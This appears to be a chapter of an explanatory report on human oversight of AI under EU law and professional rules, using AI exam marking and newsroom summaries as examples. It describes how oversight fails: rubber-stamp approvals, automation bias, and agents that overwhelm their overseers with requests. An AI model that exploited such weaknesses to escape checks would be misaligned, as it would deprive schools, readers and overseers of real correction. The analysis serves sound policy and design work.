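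The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way round the rule in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank usually couldn't give one.

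By the same reasoning, a suggested exam mark could count as the decision if teachers nearly always follow it. The ruling concerned credit, so it is uncertain whether it applies to marking. A high rate of agreement wouldn't settle the matter either. How long teachers spend on each essay and what they do with wrong suggestions would be better evidence.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what explanation people can demand. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or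 data protection authority, which decides what the customer may see.

A marking program's own written justification might not meet this standard, since such explanations often misrepresent how the program reached the mark. A school could do better by changing one feature of the essay at a time, such as its length, and reporting which changes affected the mark.

These protections don't apply when a person really makes the decision with AI's help. A student can still ask for a copy of the data a school holds about them, and in 2017 the Court held that exam answers and examiners' comments are the candidate's personal data. The student might get the program's suggested mark this way, but not an explanation of how the program reached it.

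Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in certain important decisions, even when a person made the final choice. It formally began to apply in August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027.

### Which school tools count as high-risk

According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, the AI Act treats some educational uses as high-risk because they can shape the course of a person's education and working life. The Commission, the EU's executive, gives examples of tools on either side of the line:

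| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Proposing grades for tests or assignments that count towards a final mark | Averaging the marks that teachers have given |
| Reporting on a student's progress, if teachers use the reports to decide grades | Correcting pronunciation for the student's own use |
| Watching students for signs of cheating during an exam | Checking homework for plagiarism |
| Deciding who qualifies for admission | Answering general questions about admission |

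The high-risk rules treat homework differently from exams. If the Commission treats AI detectors like plagiarism checkers, the rules would not cover a detector used on an essay written at home, even if a university accused the student because of its score. The Commission also exempts a tool that an exam supervisor uses to confirm a suspicion of cheating, on the grounds that it improves on a human activity that is already complete. But a supervisor who asks for confirmation hasn't finished deciding, and may well base the decision on the tool's answer.

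The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Suppliers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since the Greek teachers distrusted AI marking and still left many of its errors in place. A supplier might satisfy this part of the article with an on-screen warning that has no effect on the marks teachers give.

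*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily address such requirements. An inspector can confirm that the override button works, but finding out whether teachers press it at the right moments would take something like a trial with planted errors. Article 14 doesn't require a second person to check exam marks, but it is much more concrete about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

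From December 2027, schools themselves will have to assign oversight of high-risk AI systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell students that the school is using such a system. The European Union delayed these rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Even then, a marking program already on the market will remain exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the supplier first sold that type of program, so a school could buy an exempt one in 2029. Programs intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this deadline may apply to many state schools. Suppliers often replace the language model inside a product, so the exemption will often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

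### A label, or a person who has checked

The labelling duty, which the European Commission says has applied since 2 August 2026, matters more to newsrooms. The Commission's July guidelines (European Commission, 2026) give an example very close to the library story, in which a newspaper's website carries an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision. The newspaper must label the summary clearly unless a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

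The guidelines require someone with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar, having a second AI check the text, approving it at a glance or merely having an editorial policy does not count as review. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

The editor who compared the three points with the reporter's article and corrected a figure would probably qualify for the exception. If an editor approved forty summaries in ten minutes, the newspaper would have to label all forty. The guidelines set no minimum time, so a quick check by the reporter who wrote the story might be enough, though an equally quick check by someone unfamiliar with the story would not be. A newsroom could also lose the exception by accident. If a tool shortened the approved summary for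 the newspaper's phone app and changed "will vote on closing" to "will close", the newspaper would have to review the summary again or label it.

This makes superficial review a legal problem as well as an editorial one, though a regulator may have trouble proving it because a carefully checked summary and a skimmed one look the same on the page. The newspaper could defend itself with a record of who checked which facts and whether an AI changed the text afterwards. The guidelines let news organisations rely on their existing editorial procedures. That is reasonable for a newsroom that follows them, but less reassuring for one with two staff and no time to apply its policy. Breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small companies the lower figure is the limit, so a local paper with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000.

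The exception also reduces transparency. A reviewed summary needs no label, so readers may never learn that a model chose its three facts. In return, someone is responsible for the text, and readers can find that person's contact details. Publishers have a strong reason to prefer this arrangement, because labels make readers trust them less. But the editor could still qualify for the exception by checking all three facts without ever thinking of the petition.

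This rule doesn't cover chatbots' news answers, because the guidelines don't treat a summary as published if only the user who asked for it can see it. A separate part of Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear that users are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't require anyone to check the news that chatbots give.

### Professional rules can ask for more

Journalists' own standards are sometimes stricter about disclosure. The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders and partner organisations published in 2023, asks news organisations to disclose any use of AI that significantly affects how they produce or distribute journalism. Human review doesn't remove that duty. Under the charter, the newspaper should probably tell readers that a model selected the facts in the library summary, even if the editor checked it so thoroughly that the AI Act requires no label. But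 the charter is voluntary, so nobody can fine a newspaper for ignoring it.

The Associated Press's 2023 standards told staff to treat anything a generative AI tool produced as unvetted source material. This gives the editor a clearer task than "review the draft". A reporter who receives an unvetted quotation has to find out whether the person said it, however well it reads. Applied strictly, this rule would have caught the invented quotations in *The Future of Truth*.

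England's exam regulator, Ofqual, said in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its rules, although it saw a possible role for AI in checking the quality of human marking. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the major exam boards, requires teachers who use an AI tool to mark coursework to read the whole piece and decide the mark themselves, whatever the tool suggests. This is better than a rule that merely requires human involvement, because it specifies what the human must do. But following it takes up most of the time the tool might have saved, and an exam board can't easily tell whether a teacher has done so.

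### The case against requiring a human

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, made the best-known case against rules requiring human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found two problems. First, they assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, although the evidence suggests they often can't. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency can blame the employee who approved its output, and neither the supplier nor the officials who bought the system have to answer for it.

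Green proposes that, rather than simply remove the human, an agency should first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should be able to examine both before the system goes into use.

The experiments on planted errors support Green's first point, but it isn't a universal rule. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial worked well with AI, and teaching assistants who had AI suggestions gave more useful feedback. In both cases researchers tested a specific design, which is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to provide. His second point is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected if it couldn't have promised a human check.

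In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". In an engineering control loop, sensors send information to a controller, the controller adjusts a machine, and the sensors pick up the result. A human in that loop can see what an action did and correct it. A marking program has no such loop, because a student's mark goes into a report and the person who approved it seldom learns of its consequences. In everyday speech, being "kept in the loop" only means being told things. Wilson and colleagues argue that suppliers can exploit this vagueness to make a system sound safe, much as companies use "greenwashing" to make a product sound good for the environment.

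The paper adds that the law can reward the vagueness, because a decision with some human involvement may escape the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions. The guidelines on token involvement and the SCHUFA ruling have narrowed that loophole but not closed it. The paper presents no data on how often suppliers use the phrase to mislead.

It also suggests that better models may lead to worse outcomes, because people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the stronger of the two. But that finding doesn't compare working with a better AI to working with a worse one. In the earlier example of review, the better program still left fewer wrong marks (4.5%) than the worse one (8.7%), even though the teacher made the better program's marks less accurate. The paper's practical advice is still sound. When a supplier promises a "human in the loop", a school should ask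 what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

### When the system does more than one thing

Most oversight rules suit a system that produces one output for a person to accept or reject, but an AI agent carries out many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent wears people down. Users have to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan, judge each action as an expert would, and foresee what might go wrong. The agent produces text faster than they can read it and keeps asking for permission, so they start approving requests without much thought. Over time, the paper argues, they also lose the skills they would need to step in.

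Suppose a marking agent checks each essay's sources, compares it with the student's earlier work, drafts comments, proposes a mark and enters it in the school's records. If the teacher must approve all five steps for thirty essays, she has 150 approvals to give. They would take five hours at two minutes each, about as long as marking by hand. She could finish in 25 minutes by spending ten seconds on each, but she would hardly know what she had approved. If the school has her approve only the final mark, she won't see the earlier steps, where the agent may have misread a source. Checking only the final recommendation in the farming trial would have had the same weakness.

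Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could lead later models to produce poor work, because developers often train models on people's reactions. They want developers to add pauses at important moments and make it easier to see what an agent has done. They also want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them practice working without the agent.

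This position paper's claims are not equally well supported. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is still thin. The problem of volume doesn't depend on skill loss, because even a teacher with perfect skills can't examine 150 steps in 25 minutes. Still, someone could check an agent in other ways, such as by examining a random tenth of the essays in detail or barring the agent from entering marks.

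### Judging oversight by the harm it prevents

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept many of these criticisms but think that organisations can design oversight that works. Their framework came out of a week-long seminar in Germany for researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy. It defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that definition, a signature or a training certificate doesn't show that a school's oversight works.

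The framework has three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or the way people use it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts. People in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and then intervene.

Human oversight can fail at either monitoring or intervention. To monitor well, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention has to be practical in the time they have. In interviews with ten people at one European newsroom, *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) found a similar gap between a formal say over AI and real influence.

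### One school's essays

Gaube and colleagues provide a template in which an organisation describes its task, its AI system, the possible harms and the people responsible in each layer. An imaginary school, for example, could use it for a program that suggests a mark out of 10 for each of 270 history essays, which come from nine classes of thirty students and count towards their final grades. The harms might include marks that are too low for the best students, marks that hide how much help the weakest need, and complaints that nobody can answer.

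| Layer | Who is responsible | What they examine | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The class teacher | Each essay and its suggested mark, before the student sees the mark | The mark and the comments |
| Systemic | The head of history | A sample of essays from all nine classes, twice a term | The marking scheme, the program's instructions, and which essays it may mark |
| Compliance | The deputy head | Appeals, records and the exam board's rules, once a term | Whether the school may use the program for this purpose |

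The real-time layer fails first if the teacher has too little time. Suppose she needs ten minutes to read and judge an essay properly, so thirty essays take five hours. If the school has set aside only two hours because the program was supposed to save time, she can judge 12 essays and has to skim the other 18. The school could give her more time, set fewer essays that count, or use the program only for practice essays, but telling her to be careful would not solve the problem.

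The systemic layer can reveal a fault that a careful teacher would miss. Suppose the program marks strong essays one point too low on average, and the difference between its marks and a human marker's has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For a teacher with four strong students, the average difference has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √4 = 0.75 points, so a one-point shortfall could easily be chance. All nine classes together have 36 such students, which reduces the standard error to 1.5 ÷ √36 = 0.25 points. The shortfall is now four times the standard error, so the head of history can be fairly sure it is real.

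For this check, other history teachers would have to mark the 36 essays without seeing the suggestions, which takes about six hours. The head of history should choose the students by last year's results. If she picked the essays that got the highest marks in the check, she would include some because a marker had been generous, and the program would look too harsh even if it wasn't.

She could use the same 36 essays to test whether the teachers' review helps. For each essay, she would compare the program's suggestion and the class teacher's final mark with the mark from the colleague who saw neither. If the final marks are no closer to the colleague's marks than the suggestions were, the review has not reduced this harm, even if the teachers were conscientious. That would be a reason to change the design, perhaps by having teachers record their own mark before they see the program's.

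The deputy head, by contrast, needs evidence that the timetable gives teachers time to read coursework in full, if the exam board requires it. She must also make sure that a student who appeals gets an answer from someone with the power to change the mark. Finally, she must check that the supplier's contract lets the school see the suggested marks afterwards, because the head of history can't run her check without them.

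Layers of oversight can also weaken one another. When Gaube and colleagues tried the template on a hiring system, they noticed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. In the school, the teacher might relax because the head of history checks samples, and the head of history might assume that the teacher has read everything. It helps to divide the work clearly, with the teacher responsible for individual marks and the head of history for patterns. The framework allows one person to fill all three roles, as might happen in a small school, but then nobody independent checks her work.

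Gaube and colleagues also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that it made people's responsibilities clearer, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm. The definition also leaves the school to decide which harms count and how to weigh them. For example, a review might correct ten marks that were one point too low but wrongly fail one student, and the school would have to decide whether that is an improvement.

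It also leaves open what to do when nobody can oversee a system well. Green would say the school shouldn't use the program for that decision. If teachers had no time to read the essays and the sample showed that their review changed nothing, the school could stop using the program for marks that count and keep it for comments on first drafts, where a mistake would harm a student much less.
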